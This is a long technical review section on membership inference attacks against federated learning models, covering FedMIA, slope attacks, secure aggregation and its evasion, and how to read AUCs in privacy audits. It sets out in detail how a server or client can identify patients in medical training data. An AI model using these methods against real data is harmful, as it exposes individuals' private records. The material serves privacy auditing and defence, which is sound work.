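On the CIFAR data sets, following the model across training rounds barely changed the AUC but identified many more members at a low FPR. An outsider with only the final model is therefore at a larger disadvantage than the AUC indicates. On the simple medical images, the model was perfectly accurate on both training and test records, and the slope did not distinguish them.

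The server's access to individual client models raised the slope attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 0.80. At an FPR of 0.1%, though, the attack identified only slightly more members from the client models (3.0%) than from the global model (2.6%). On CIFAR-100, it identified more from the global model (15.2%) than from the client models (12.8%). Chang and colleagues suspect that the slope is more reliable for the global model because that model follows a steadier path.

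The CIFAR-100 model classified 100% of its training images correctly but only 34% of test images, so it was an easy target. A better-trained model would probably leak less to this attack, as better-trained models do to LiRA.

### FedMIA: the other clients as shadow models

LiRA needs models trained without the record in question, and a federated server receives some every round. If one hospital holds a patient's record, the other hospitals' models usually haven't trained on it. Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *FedMIA* (2025), use them in place of shadow models. For each round, the server:

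1. computes the gradient that the record would produce on the global model, and measures how closely each client's update points in the same direction;
2. fits a bell curve to the values from the clients it isn't targeting;
3. calculates the chance that a value from this curve would be lower than the target client's.

The membership score is the average of these chances over all rounds. If the target's values lie 1.5, 0.5 and 2 standard deviations above the others' average in three rounds, the chances are 0.93, 0.69 and 0.98, and the score is 0.87. A non-member should score around 0.5. In a second version, the server uses each client model's loss on the record instead of the gradient comparison.

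Before fitting the curve, the server discards any client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the mean, since that client may have trained on the record. This filter never removes anyone in a federation of ten, because none of the nine values can be more than about 2.8 standard deviations from their mean.

The main tests used ten clients and 300 rounds. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. DermNet is a collection of photographs of skin diseases.

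| Model under attack | Loss on a single model | Loss over the rounds | FedMIA, gradient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.67, 0.4% | 0.73, 16.8% | 0.89, 68.7% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 0.58, 0.2% | 0.82, 25.3% | 0.89, 67.0% |
| DermNet, AlexNet | 0.68, 0.3% | 0.94, 22.8% | 0.87, 62.3% |
| DermNet, ResNet18 | 0.51, 0.3% | 0.52, 32.2% | 0.62, 31.8% |

FedMIA finds far more members than the simpler attack on three of the four models, including one where its AUC is lower. In the last row, an attacker with an AUC of 0.52 finds nearly a third of members while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. Both figures can hold only if most of the remaining members rank below the non-members.

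The gap between designs was smaller in Bai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which trained a CIFAR-100 model with ten clients over 100 rounds. FedMIA's gradient version reached an AUC of 0.82, and the better of two slope attacks reached 0.80. Seven attacks that follow training across rounds had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.89.

### Local training, small clients and unlike data

More passes over the data in each round let a client's model fit that client's records more closely before averaging. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of passes from one to nine, FedMIA became much more effective, and the attack that tracks the loss over the rounds also improved.

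At the other extreme, each client can send a single gradient per round. Chang and colleagues tried this for 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and judged the risk low. At an FPR of 0.5%, the slope attacks found at most 2.7% of members, compared with 8.4% under federated averaging. But the AUC was higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.69 under averaging, so less local training doesn't lower leakage by every measure. Test accuracy also fell sharply, to 53.6%.

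Clients with small training sets are more exposed through the global model because each record has more influence on it. With ten clients, cutting each client's training set from a tenth of the data to a hundredth raised the slope attack's TPR from 8.6% to 52.1% at an FPR of 2%. Increasing the number of these small clients from ten to 100 reduced the TPR to 22.9%. The accuracy of Nasr and colleagues' client attacker also fell, from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

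Adding clients had the opposite effect on FedMIA. Averaging over more clients reduces each record's effect on the global model, but the server still receives every client's model before averaging and has more models to compare. Joining a larger federation therefore protects a hospital better against the other hospitals than against the server.

The same two studies also disagree about what happens when clients' data differ, as when hospitals have different mixes of diagnoses. Both controlled the mix with a parameter β; smaller values make clients less alike. Chang and colleagues found that average leakage fell as clients became less alike, though it varied more between clients. Zhu and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply. At β = 0.1 on AlexNet, FedMIA's gradient version identified 98.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, up from 67.0% with an even split.

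Zhu and colleagues' choice of non-members probably explains much of the difference. In Chang and colleagues' standard design, members and non-members come from the same client. Zhu and colleagues took non-members from the test set and from other clients, so an image's class could suggest which client it came from. They point out that if a client holds only one class, an attacker can do well using the label alone. Some of the 98.4% therefore comes from recognising the kind of data a client holds rather than from its model memorising individual records. A real server could use the same clue if it knew roughly which patients each hospital treats.

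The ranges also differ. Chang and colleagues treat β = 1 as an even split. With ten clients, that setting gives each client 10% of a class on average, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so clients were still quite different even in their most even split.

### What secure aggregation hides

Suppose three hospitals each multiply one weight from their model by their share of the records, and want the sum of the results. The values are 12, 30 and 25, and totals wrap round at 100, so 212 becomes 12. Each hospital splits its value into three random numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

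| Value to hide | Share for hospital 1 | Share for hospital 2 | Share for hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1: 12 | 57 | 81 | 74 |
| Hospital 2: 30 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Hospital 3: 25 | 90 | 13 | 22 |
| **Total sent to the server** | **92** | **14** | **61** |

The server adds 92, 14 and 61 to get 167, which wraps to 67, the correct sum. No single hospital can recover another's value from the shares it receives. The method requires at least three participants, because with only two, either could subtract its own value from the sum to get the other's. Even with three, two colluding hospitals could expose the third's value.

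In *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2024), Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues used a version of this protocol to train a model on brain scans. A server using the shadow-model attack could identify one client's training records under ordinary averaging but not under secure aggregation. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's precision fell from 61–70% to about 50%.

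Both experiments attack individual client models, which secure aggregation hides. Mitrovska and colleagues note that the protocol should in theory make no difference to an attacker who doesn't care which client a record came from. The server still has the global model from every round, so it can run the slope attack just as a client can. FedMIA no longer works because it needs each client's separate updates.

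*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang et al., 2022) derives upper limits on what the summed updates reveal about one user's data. When each user sends a single gradient per round, the limit falls as the number of users grows. In the paper's experiments, leakage increased with the number of rounds.

A server may also be able to separate the sums if different clients take part in different rounds. If it has the sums A + B, B + C and A + C of three clients' updates, it can add the first and third, subtract the second and halve the result to get A. Updates change between rounds, so this gives only an estimate of a client's average update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an earlier attack that infers membership from such estimates, and reports better results from separating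 only the features the attacker needs. Separation fails if the same clients take part in every round, as four hospitals might, because every sum has the same contributors.

Protecting the released model is a separate task. *FPLIER* (2026) assigns this task to differential privacy. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tests the combined result for membership leakage even with secure aggregation.

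All these protections are weaker if the server is dishonest. Nasr and colleagues' attacks became more accurate in every test when the server or a client manipulated training to make members stand out. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can bypass secure aggregation regardless of how many users take part. The protocol protects the models that clients send, but it doesn't ensure that the server sends them the model it promised.

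## Which attacker does best on the same federated model?

No published study seems to run a threshold, a logistic-regression and an MLP attacker on one federated model and give a ROC curve for each. The closest studies compare thresholds with one another, a trained classifier with several thresholds, or an MLP with a logistic regression that uses a different measurement. In these studies, the attacker's position and the quantity it measures usually change the AUC more than the type of classifier does.

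### What a fair comparison needs

The AUC depends on both the attacker and the model under attack. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the same loss threshold did far better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. An MLP that reaches an AUC of 0.90 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than a threshold that reaches 0.75 in another. For a fair comparison, all the attackers have to score the same records on the same trained model, from the same position in the federation.

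For a fair comparison, the attackers also need the same labelled examples, kept apart from the test records. Even the threshold attacker can use these examples, to choose its direction and cut-off. If an experimenter fits the MLP on the target's real members but gives the threshold attacker only the average training loss, the MLP may do better because it had more information. Trying twenty network designs and reporting the best test result also favours the network, because it had twenty chances to score well while the threshold attacker had one.

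Whether the attackers should share features depends on what the experiment is for. An auditor measuring how much a model leaks can give each attacker the features that suit it best. An experimenter testing whether an MLP extracts more than a logistic regression has to give both the same set of two or more features, because a logistic regression on a single feature ranks records in the same order as a threshold on that feature.

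The experimenter needs several training runs and should compare the attackers on each one. Suppose a threshold attacker has AUCs of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78 on three trained models, and a logistic-regression attacker has 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80. The logistic regression is ahead by 0.02 on every model. Comparing only the averages and standard deviations can hide this lead, because the averages are 0.74 and 0.76 and each attacker's standard deviation is 0.04. Most of that variation comes from the models, which are the same for both attackers.

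Finally, the comparison needs the whole ROC curve, including the TPR at a low FPR. Precision and recall describe each attacker at one cut-off, so an attacker can look weak simply because its cut-off is badly placed.

### An MLP on confidences against a logistic regression on gradients

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez come closest to a fair comparison of the two trained attackers. In their first experiment, three clients with 10,000 records each trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 for 10 rounds. In a second, three clients trained a model on Purchase100, a shopping dataset with 100 styles, for 20 rounds. Each client made five passes over its data per round.

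The MLP attacker is a new version of CS-MIA, which Gu, Bai and Xu published in 2022. It measures the model's confidence in the record's true class after every round and passes the 10 or 20 numbers to a network with 64 hidden units. The logistic-regression attacker also uses one number per round, the size of the record's gradient in the model's last layer.

Both attackers learn from a shadow model that takes part in the federation's rounds. In each round, the server copies the current global model and trains the copy on outside data that resembles the target client's. The server then measures the copy's outputs on those records and on held-out records. A client that attacks the others doesn't need a shadow model, because its own model and training records serve the same purpose.

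The experiments test an attacker in three positions. A passive server follows the protocol and examines one client's models. A malicious server averages that client's model only with the shadow model, so the other clients' updates no longer dilute it. An attacking client sees only the global models. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.02.

| Data set | Position | MLP on confidences | Logistic regression on gradient sizes |
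|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | passive server | 0.93 | **0.95** |
| CIFAR-100 | malicious server | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | client | **0.82** | 0.78 |
| Purchase100 | passive server | **0.76** | 0.73 |
| Purchase100 | malicious server | **0.76** | 0.74 |
| Purchase100 | client | 0.72 | **0.73** |

Neither attacker is consistently better, and the largest gap is 0.04. With ten runs and a typical standard deviation of 0.01, each average is uncertain by about 0.003, so the gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.01 could come from rounding.

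The attacker's position mattered much more on CIFAR-100 than on Purchase100. Moving from a client to a passive server raised the MLP's AUC by 0.11 and the logistic regression's by 0.17 on CIFAR-100, but added at most 0.04 on Purchase100. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez suggest that the image networks' high-dimensional gradients preserve more information about individual records, which a client, unlike a server, largely can't use.

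The ranking also changes with the measure. For the passive server on Purchase100, the MLP has the higher AUC, but the logistic regression is slightly more accurate (71% against 70%). Both find 93–94% of members with a precision of 64%, so they also flag slightly more than half of the non-members. On CIFAR-100, by the same calculation, the MLP flags about 19% of non-members and the logistic regression about 17%. The study reports no TPR at a low FPR, so it doesn't show which attacker would be better at identifying individual members with few false accusations.

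Using logistic regression instead of the MLP saved no time. Training the CIFAR-100 model took 185 seconds without an attack and 244 seconds with either attacker running on the server. On Purchase100, training took 46 seconds without an attack, 70 with the MLP and 75 with logistic regression. Most of the server's extra time goes into training the shadow model, which both attackers need. Logistic regression was probably slower on Purchase100 because computing a gradient takes more work than reading a probability.

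### Classifier and feature change together

The two attackers differ in both their classifier and their measurement, so the results don't show which of the two matters. For the passive server on CIFAR-100, the study fills only two of the four cells that would be needed:

| | Confidence in the true class | Size of the last-layer gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | not tested | 0.95 |
| MLP | 0.93 | not tested |

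The same two AUCs would result if the gradient were the better measurement by 0.02 and the classifiers were equally good, or if the gradient were better by 0.05 and the MLP were the better classifier by 0.03.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the two measurements to perform similarly. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights has the size

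gradient size = ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

where p is the list of probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, h is the list of values that enter the last layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. For records A, B and C from the first section, ‖p − y‖ is 0.06, 0.46 and 1.37. That is the same order as the loss, which was 0.05, 0.51 and 3.91. The gradient attacker therefore receives roughly what the confidence attacker receives, plus the size of h, which can change the order.

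Attacking with the gradient still has a practical advantage, because the gradient exists for any model trained by gradient descent. A model that predicts a drug dose doesn't output a confidence for a true class, so CS-MIA can't attack it.

The study also does not include a threshold attacker. A cut-off on the last round's confidence, or on the slope across rounds, would have shown how much the two classifiers gained from training.

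### The row-mixing error in the earlier MLP study

Gu, Bai and Xu reported outstanding results for CS-MIA compared with other attacks. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez asked for the code, found a mistake in it, and reported the mistake to Gu and colleagues in February 2024.

The attack training set should have one row per record and one column per round. The code built this table one column at a time, and the data loader unintentionally shuffled the records each time. A row could therefore combine the confidence in record 2 from the first and third rounds with the confidence in record 1 from the second. Members were shuffled only among members and non-members only among non-members, so every row still had the right label, which makes the error easy to miss.

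Suppose an easy member has confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 over three rounds, and a hard member has 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Mixing their values within each round could give the rows (0.20, 0.95, 0.60) and (0.90, 0.40, 0.99). No real record behaves like that, so a classifier fitted on these rows learns patterns that don't occur in a real attack.

If the test rows are mixed as well, the error inflates the AUC. Suppose confidences follow bell curves with an average of 0.6 for members and 0.5 for non-members, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each record keeps the same confidence for ten rounds. An attacker that averages a record's ten values gains nothing over a single round, and its AUC is 0.64. But if each row contains ten different records, averaging shrinks the standard deviation to 0.06, and the AUC rises to 0.87, because the attacker is now judging a group of ten records that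 are all members or all non-members, which is easier than judging one.

The corrected version scored consistently lower than Gu and colleagues had reported. The table above uses the corrected scores, so tracking confidence across rounds is still an effective attack on CIFAR-100. Experimenters can check for the error by confirming that a record's confidence in one round correlates with its confidence in the next.

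### Three thresholds on one federated model

*Res-MIA* compares only threshold attacks, but it tests them on the same model, with the same access and the same records. Ten clients, each with 5,000 images, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to about 85% test accuracy. The attacker, an outsider who can query the final global model, scored 1,000 training images, drawn equally from the ten clients, and 1,000 test images.

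| Quantity that the attacker thresholds | AUC | Accuracy | FPR when the TPR is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.75 | 69% | 38% |
| Entropy | 0.68 | 64% | 45% |
| Fall in confidence as the image loses detail | 0.88 | 81% | 19% |

The loss gives an AUC 0.07 higher than the entropy does, probably because entropy ignores the true class. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the sampling error in each AUC is only about 0.01. However, the paper reports one trained model and no repeated runs, so the gap could differ for another model.

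The last row is the paper's own attack. It halves the width and height of a 32×32 image five times, down to a single pixel, and enlarges each smaller version back to full size. It queries the model at every stage and records how far the confidence in the originally predicted class falls. The reasoning is that a model relies on fine detail to recognise its training images, so its confidence should fall faster for members than for non-members.

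Its AUC of 0.88 deserves some caution. The score is the average fall in confidence per step, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last confidences count. The last image has been reduced to one pixel, so it is a single flat colour and should look nearly the same whichever method enlarges it. Yet the AUC reportedly drops from 0.88 to 0.72 when smooth interpolation replaces pixel copying, and the paper's formula doesn't explain a drop that large. This doubt doesn't affect the loss and entropy results, which use only the original image.

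If the 0.88 holds up, a threshold on a well-chosen quantity beat a threshold on the loss by 0.13 without any fitting. That is more than three times the largest gap between the MLP and the logistic regression in the previous experiment.

### A trained classifier against six thresholds

*Design and Implementation of a Privacy Auditing Component* (Gao, 2024), a student report from the University of Zurich, tests a trained classifier and several threshold attacks on the same federated models. It studies decentralised federated learning, in which there is no server and each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours. Ten participants trained for ten rounds and attacked the models after each round.

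Gao compared a classifier trained on the probabilities of one shadow model with six simple rules. One rule checks only whether the prediction is correct, one uses the highest probability, and one uses the entropy. The other three use the confidence, entropy and modified entropy, each with separate cut-offs for each class that the attacker takes from a shadow model.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 in the last round, with every participant connected to every other. The last two columns follow from Gao's precision and recall if the test had equal numbers of members and non-members.

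| Attacker | Precision | Members found | Non-members flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 53.5% | 29.3% | 25% | 0.04 |
| Correct prediction or not | 56.4% | 84.8% | 66% | **0.19** |
| Highest probability | 53.8% | 42.4% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 53.5% | 50.9% | 44% | 0.07 |
| Confidence, cut-off per class | 54.9% | 27.6% | 23% | 0.05 |
| Entropy, cut-off per class | 53.4% | 26.4% | 23% | 0.03 |
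| Modified entropy, cut-off per class | 54.9% | 28.0% | 23% | 0.05 |

The crudest rule did best, and the trained classifier was among the weakest attackers. When the participants trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, the classifier's precision fell to 49.9%, no better than chance, and the crude rule's was 51.8%.

Gao's explanation is that the shadow model imitated the target poorly. The attacker trained it in the ordinary way, on its own data, whereas the target was an average of several participants' models. The classifier could work against an ordinary model trained on 2,500 images, where its AUC rose from 0.52 after 10 passes over the data to 0.81 after 100. The rule that checks correctness needs no calibration, so a poor shadow model doesn't affect it. The server in the December 2025 study avoided much of this problem by starting its shadow model from the global model in every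 round. That may partly explain why its trained attackers did so well, although the targets were also different.

A classifier with a badly placed cut-off might still rank the records well, but Gao's federated table omits the AUC needed to check this. The comparison also favours the thresholds on highest probability and entropy, because Gao tried several cut-offs for each and kept the one with the best balance of precision and recall, which requires knowing who the members are.

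The report also probably contains clerical errors. The trained classifier has the same six figures for plain CIFAR-10 as for heavily altered images, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. In another table, using ten shadow models instead of one raises the AUC by 0.027 or 0.028 in all 20 settings, and separate experiments would rarely produce such uniform gains. The result is a reason to include simple rules in every test, but it's weak evidence that they are better than trained classifiers.

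### Trained attackers tested without a rival

Other federated studies run a single trained attacker, which makes their results hard to interpret.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, use a logistic regression on the highest predicted probability, the loss and the entropy. They fit it on a shadow model and apply it to the global model. The targets are digit recognisers that eight clients trained on MNIST for 15 rounds. The paper is mainly about making clients' explanations of a model's predictions agree, and it uses the attack to check that the new method doesn't add leakage.

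The paper's figures can't show how well the attacker works. It reports an attack accuracy of 0.570 and a largest advantage of 0.015 for ordinary federated averaging on data that differed strongly between clients. If half the test records are members, as the paper specifies, an accuracy of 0.570 requires an advantage of at least 0.14. On evenly split data, the accuracy was 0.460 for federated averaging and 0.434 for the new method, and the paper counts the lower figure as better privacy. But an attacker that is right 43.4% of the time would be right 56.6% of the time if it reversed every guess. Running a loss threshold on the same models would have helped to show whether they leaked in the usual direction.

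In *FedOnco-Bench*, Marella, Veluru and Erukude (2025) attacked a model that outlines tumours on synthetic CT scans, which five clients had trained for 100 rounds. A classifier fitted on shadow-model outputs reached an AUC of 0.72 against the model trained with federated averaging. When the clients added noise to their training for differential privacy, the AUC was 0.25, which Marella and colleagues describe as near random guessing.

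With 500 members and 500 non-members, random guessing would produce AUCs within a few hundredths of 0.5. An AUC of 0.25 means the classifier usually ranked non-members above members, and reversing its ranking would give 0.75. The AUC also stayed at 0.25 throughout training, whereas leakage normally grows as the model fits its data. Either the classifier learned a direction from its shadow model that was wrong for the noisy target, or there is a mistake in the measurement, and the experiment doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which.

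A complex attacker can also perform close to chance. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) tests Nasr and colleagues' white-box network in the server's position, where the original study had reported accuracies of up to 85%. In the new tests, both the accuracy and the AUC were close to 0.5. The target models may have leaked little, or the network may have been badly fitted. Testing a simple loss threshold on the same models would have helped distinguish these explanations, because an AUC well above 0.5 would have pointed to the network as the problem.

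### When a more complex attacker pays

More inputs don't always help a trained attacker. In 2021, Zari, Xu and Neglia built a simpler alternative to Nasr and colleagues' network that uses only the probability the model assigns to the true class in each round, instead of gradients and layer outputs. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), the simpler attack was more accurate on CIFAR-100, against both AlexNet and DenseNet, but less accurate on the shopping data. Both attacks need some known members of the training data.

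Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found some support for more elaborate attacks on tabular data, the kind most hospitals hold. They tested centralised and federated models, attacking the federated ones as an outsider with only the final model. Even against overfitted models, the attacks did only marginally better than random guessing. Against models that generalise well, attacks that train no model failed, while some that do train models had limited success. This isn't quite evidence for complex classifiers, because the second group includes LiRA, which still applies a cut-off to one number.

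A logistic regression can beat a threshold when it has several measurements that order the records differently, such as confidences from successive rounds. An MLP can improve on the logistic regression only if the pattern is non-linear and the attacker has enough labelled examples. In the December 2025 study, an attacking client had 10,000 labelled members of its own, and the MLP had only about 830 parameters for CIFAR-100. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain why the MLP did no better than the logistic regression from the server's position. A more likely reason is that confidence rises faster for members, which a linear rule can capture.

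In a federation of phones, by contrast, one client may hold only a few dozen records. An MLP fitted on those would probably overfit, so a threshold attacker is the safer choice.

An auditor can use these conditions to know what to expect, but they don't justify leaving an attacker out. In the timings above, the shadow model takes up most of the server's time, and fitting another classifier to the same outputs adds little. A hospital could run TensorFlow Privacy's attackers on the final global model and on its own client model with little extra work. Auditors can also combine attackers. In the NIST exercise, de Carvalho Bertoli fed the scores of seven trained attackers, along with the loss, to a final classifier.

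## What does an AUC near 0.5 show, and what does it leave open?

An AUC near 0.5 shows that one attacker, using one kind of measurement, ranked one set of members and non-members about as well as random guessing would. If a hospital runs a loss threshold on its final global model and gets an AUC of 0.50 on thousands of records, an outsider who copies that attack will learn almost nothing about a typical patient. Such a result does not show that the model doesn't reveal who was in its training data, though people often read it that way.

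### A few exposed records barely move the AUC

Carlini and colleagues imagine an attacker who is certain about 0.1% of members and guesses about everyone else. One member in 1,000 outranks every non-member, and the others outrank a random non-member half the time:

AUC = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

The printed figure of about 51% looks like a slip. Even if the attacker were certain about 0.1% of non-members as well as 0.1% of members, and guessed on the rest, the AUC would only reach 0.501. For a model trained on 700,000 patients, 0.1% of members is 700 people whose membership the attacker knows with certainty.

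*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes an extreme case, a program that reveals only whether one named record is in the training data. Across a whole data set, no attacker's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than one divided by the number of records. The program therefore looks safer as the data set grows, although the named person remains fully exposed. Measuring the TPR at a low FPR doesn't reveal this exposure either, because it is still an average over all members.

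Real models have a milder version of the problem. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and it identified 4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. They also measured the attack on each image separately, using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images. For the most exposed image, the attack recognised 99.9% of the models that had trained on it and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of those that hadn't. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

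Few auditors can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues suggest planting "canaries", records chosen to be about as exposed as the worst real ones, and scoring the attack only on those. With 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries and 64 models, they got a ROC curve close to that of the most exposed image. The attack's true-positive rate on the 500 most exposed real images was only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

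Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, looked for the same pattern in seven collections of clinical data, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each collection they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then calculated a separate AUC for each record, which measures how well the model's confidence separates the models that trained on the record from those that didn't. As in LiRA, they rescaled the confidences and assumed bell curves, which gives

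record's AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations with and without the record. The two invented pictures from the LiRA example earlier would have AUCs of 0.64 (the ordinary one) and 0.998 (the unusual one).

The ROC curves for all records together stayed close to the diagonal, but in every dataset a small group of patients was highly exposed. The size of this group depended on the model. On photographs of skin conditions, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with a small network, but about one in ten did with a much larger network pretrained on 14 million ordinary images.

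*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, in Physics World, quotes Knolle as saying that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning." Patients of rare kinds were often the most exposed. In a mammography collection, images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole collection, although the models predicted only breast density.

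Each patient's score in this study is the highest among that patient's records, which raises it slightly. With 100 models on each side, a record that leaks nothing can easily score 0.54 by chance, and the highest of 20 such records would typically score about 0.58. This effect is too small to produce scores of 0.95. Knolle and colleagues also point out that federated training doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack needs only the finished model.

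### The attacker may be using the wrong rule

Suppose four non-members have membership scores of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and two members have scores of 5 and 6. Each member scores higher than two non-members and lower than the other two, so four of the eight pairs of one member and one non-member are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.5. But an attacker who uses two cut-offs and labels records with scores between 3 and 8 as members classifies all six records correctly.

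The problem is visible in the ROC curve but not in the AUC. As the cut-off drops from the highest score, the curve runs along the bottom to an FPR of 0.5, rises vertically to a TPR of 1, and then runs along the top. At a cut-off of 5, the attacker finds both members and flags half of the non-members, for an advantage of 0.5. Plotting the scores of members and non-members side by side would make the pattern obvious.

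A neural network can learn such a rule if it has enough examples, but a near-chance AUC from a network isn't conclusive either. The kind of network Liu and colleagues tested on location data learned a simpler rule than the best one unless it was trained on a very large number of examples.

Defences can also make a standard attack understate leakage. Aerni and colleagues re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10. One changes the model's confidences at random but keeps the order of the classes, so an attacker who relies on the exact confidence is partly measuring noise. Another learns general features from unlabelled images, then trains a simple classifier on top, so an attack aimed at the classifier can miss what the first stage memorised. When Aerni and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence and scored them on canaries, they found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation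 had. Part of the increase came from adapting the attacks and part from using canaries.

### Sampling error

If the scores carry no information about membership, every ordering of the records is equally likely. The AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

for m members and n non-members, assuming no ties. About 95% of tests on a model that leaks nothing will give an AUC within two standard errors of 0.5.

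| Members | Non-members | Standard error | Usual range of the AUC under pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0.053 | 0.40–0.60 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.038 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47–0.53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.49–0.51 |

The smaller group limits the precision. A hospital with 60 held-out patients gains little by testing 1,000 members instead of 100.

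Sampling error can also hide a real leak. An AUC of 0.52 from 100 members and 100 non-members is compatible with a true value of 0.60, about what a loss threshold achieved against several of the CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier. No test of ordinary size can use AUC to detect the attacker who is certain about 0.1% of members. That attacker's AUC is 0.5005, and it would take about 2.7 million members and as many non-members to put this two standard errors above chance.

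When an attacker is sure about only a few records and is right about them, the top of the ranking is much more informative than the AUC. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, if the attacker is sure about ten records, the top ten would all be members. Random guessing would produce that result only about once in 1,000 tests.

The formula accounts only for chance variation in which records the experimenter tested. Retraining the model with a different random seed can also change the AUC, so a developer who plans to retrain needs results from several runs.

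### The wrong position or the wrong round

In a federation, an AUC applies only to the model the attacker tested. In one of the FedMIA experiments described earlier, a loss threshold on a single model had an AUC of 0.58, while a server that compared the clients' updates reached 0.89. An auditor who ran only the first test would have concluded that the federation was nearly safe.

Wasif and colleagues tested only the weakest of these positions. Their attacker can query the final global model and knows its design, the training method and the number of clients, but doesn't know which client held the record. With eight clients and 15 rounds, a server would have received up to 120 client models, none of which the test covers. According to the *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, a server also has information besides the client models, including the identity of the clients in each round, the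 classes each client holds and sometimes the size of its data set.

Nasr and colleagues' server attack was far more accurate late in training than early on, so a federation that measures an AUC of 0.5 after a few rounds and keeps training has to measure again.

The AUC can also depend on how a member is defined. The same attacker may have an AUC near 0.5 when distinguishing one hospital's records from the rest of the federation's, but a much higher AUC when distinguishing the federation's records from outside ones.

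### Non-members from somewhere else

Ye and colleagues warn that an audit can overestimate or underestimate leakage if the non-members don't come from the same population as the training data. For example, if scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and members average 0.36 higher than non-members from the same hospital, the AUC is 0.60. If the non-members instead come from a hospital whose scans are easier to classify, which raises their scores by 0.36, the AUC falls to 0.50 and the attack no longer detects the leak. If that hospital's scans are harder by the same amount, the AUC rises to 0.69.

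Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models, one trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. For each model, 25,000 images from its own source served as members and 25,000 from the other source as non-members. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. A model usually does better on the kind of X-ray it trained on, even for images it has never seen, and this would raise both AUCs. A difference in how easy the two collections are for every model can't explain both results, because it would raise one AUC and lower the other. Using held-out images from the same hospital as non-members would show how much of the AUC comes from memorising individual patients. Knolle and colleagues argue that the figures are still relevant to practical risk because real attackers will often face a similar mixture of sources.

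### What the best attacker could do at an AUC of 0.51

If an auditor somehow knew the AUC of the best possible attacker from a given position, and not just the AUC of the attacker they ran, it would put an upper limit on the damage any attacker in that position could do.

The best attacker's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. An attacker can flip a weighted coin to choose between two cut-offs, and changing the weight reaches every point on the line between their two points on the curve. If the curve dipped below that line, the coin-flipping attacker would do better than the best attacker, which is impossible.

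Now take any point on the curve, with a false-positive rate of FPR and a true-positive rate of TPR. The curve lies on or above the two lines joining this point to the corners of the graph, and the area under those lines is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. It follows that

TPR − FPR ≤ 2 × AUC − 1

The left-hand side is the advantage, so the best attacker's AUC limits every attacker's advantage.

| AUC of the best attacker | Largest possible advantage | Largest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
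|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 2.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 20.1% |

An attack with an AUC of 0.51 can still do serious harm. For example, if half the candidates are members, an attacker with a TPR of 2.1% at an FPR of 0.1% correctly identifies 21 members for every non-member it wrongly flags. The attacker who is certain about 0.1% of members exactly reaches the limit in the first row.

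The limit doesn't apply to an ordinary attacker's AUC. In the six-record example, the AUC is 0.5 and the advantage is also 0.5, although the formula would allow an advantage of zero. This can happen because the ROC curve isn't concave. The same attacker could raise its AUC to 0.75 by choosing at random between flagging nobody and using the cut-off of 5.
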